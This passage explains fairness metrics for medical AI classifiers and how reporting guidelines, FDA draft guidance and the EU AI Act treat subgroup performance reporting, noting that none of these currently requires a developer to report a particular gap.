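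No fairness metric can establish whether a classifier complies with discrimination law. Matos and colleagues note that meeting the four-fifths rule, which people often associate with US law, is neither necessary nor sufficient to comply with the law on disparate impact. Under this rule, one group's rate of favourable decisions should be at least 80% of another's. They consider conditional statistical parity a better fit with EU non-discrimination law. This metric compares groups' rates of positive calls among patients who are alike in legitimate respects, such as their other illnesses.

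### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Reporting guidelines recommend examining subgroups but don't specify which metric to use. TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 guideline for clinical prediction models, calls for performance estimates with confidence intervals in key subgroups. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues count 11 of its 27 items that encourage developers to consider underserved populations. Matos and colleagues find that TRIPOD+AI and two other sets of recommendations, FUTURE-AI and STANDING Together, give little specific guidance on fairness. They attribute this partly to researchers' poor understanding of the metrics.

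In its draft guidance, the FDA recommends that companies plan subgroup analyses by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment. It also asks them to explain how they chose their thresholds and state whether they calibrated the scores. Its recommendations for the subgroup plan don't prescribe a metric for comparing the groups.

Under the draft, a company needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result in a subgroup only if it makes a specific claim about performance in that subgroup. Otherwise the standard is "reasonable numbers of patients", which could be too few to detect a large gap.

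The guidance is not binding and was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finalising it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA had placed it in the second tier on an earlier list.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets binding duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need outside certification. Developers must examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must describe how the system performs for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. Developers must also document the metrics they used to measure accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects, but they can choose which ones to use.

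*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For now, neither those duties nor the FDA's draft requires a developer to report any particular gap.
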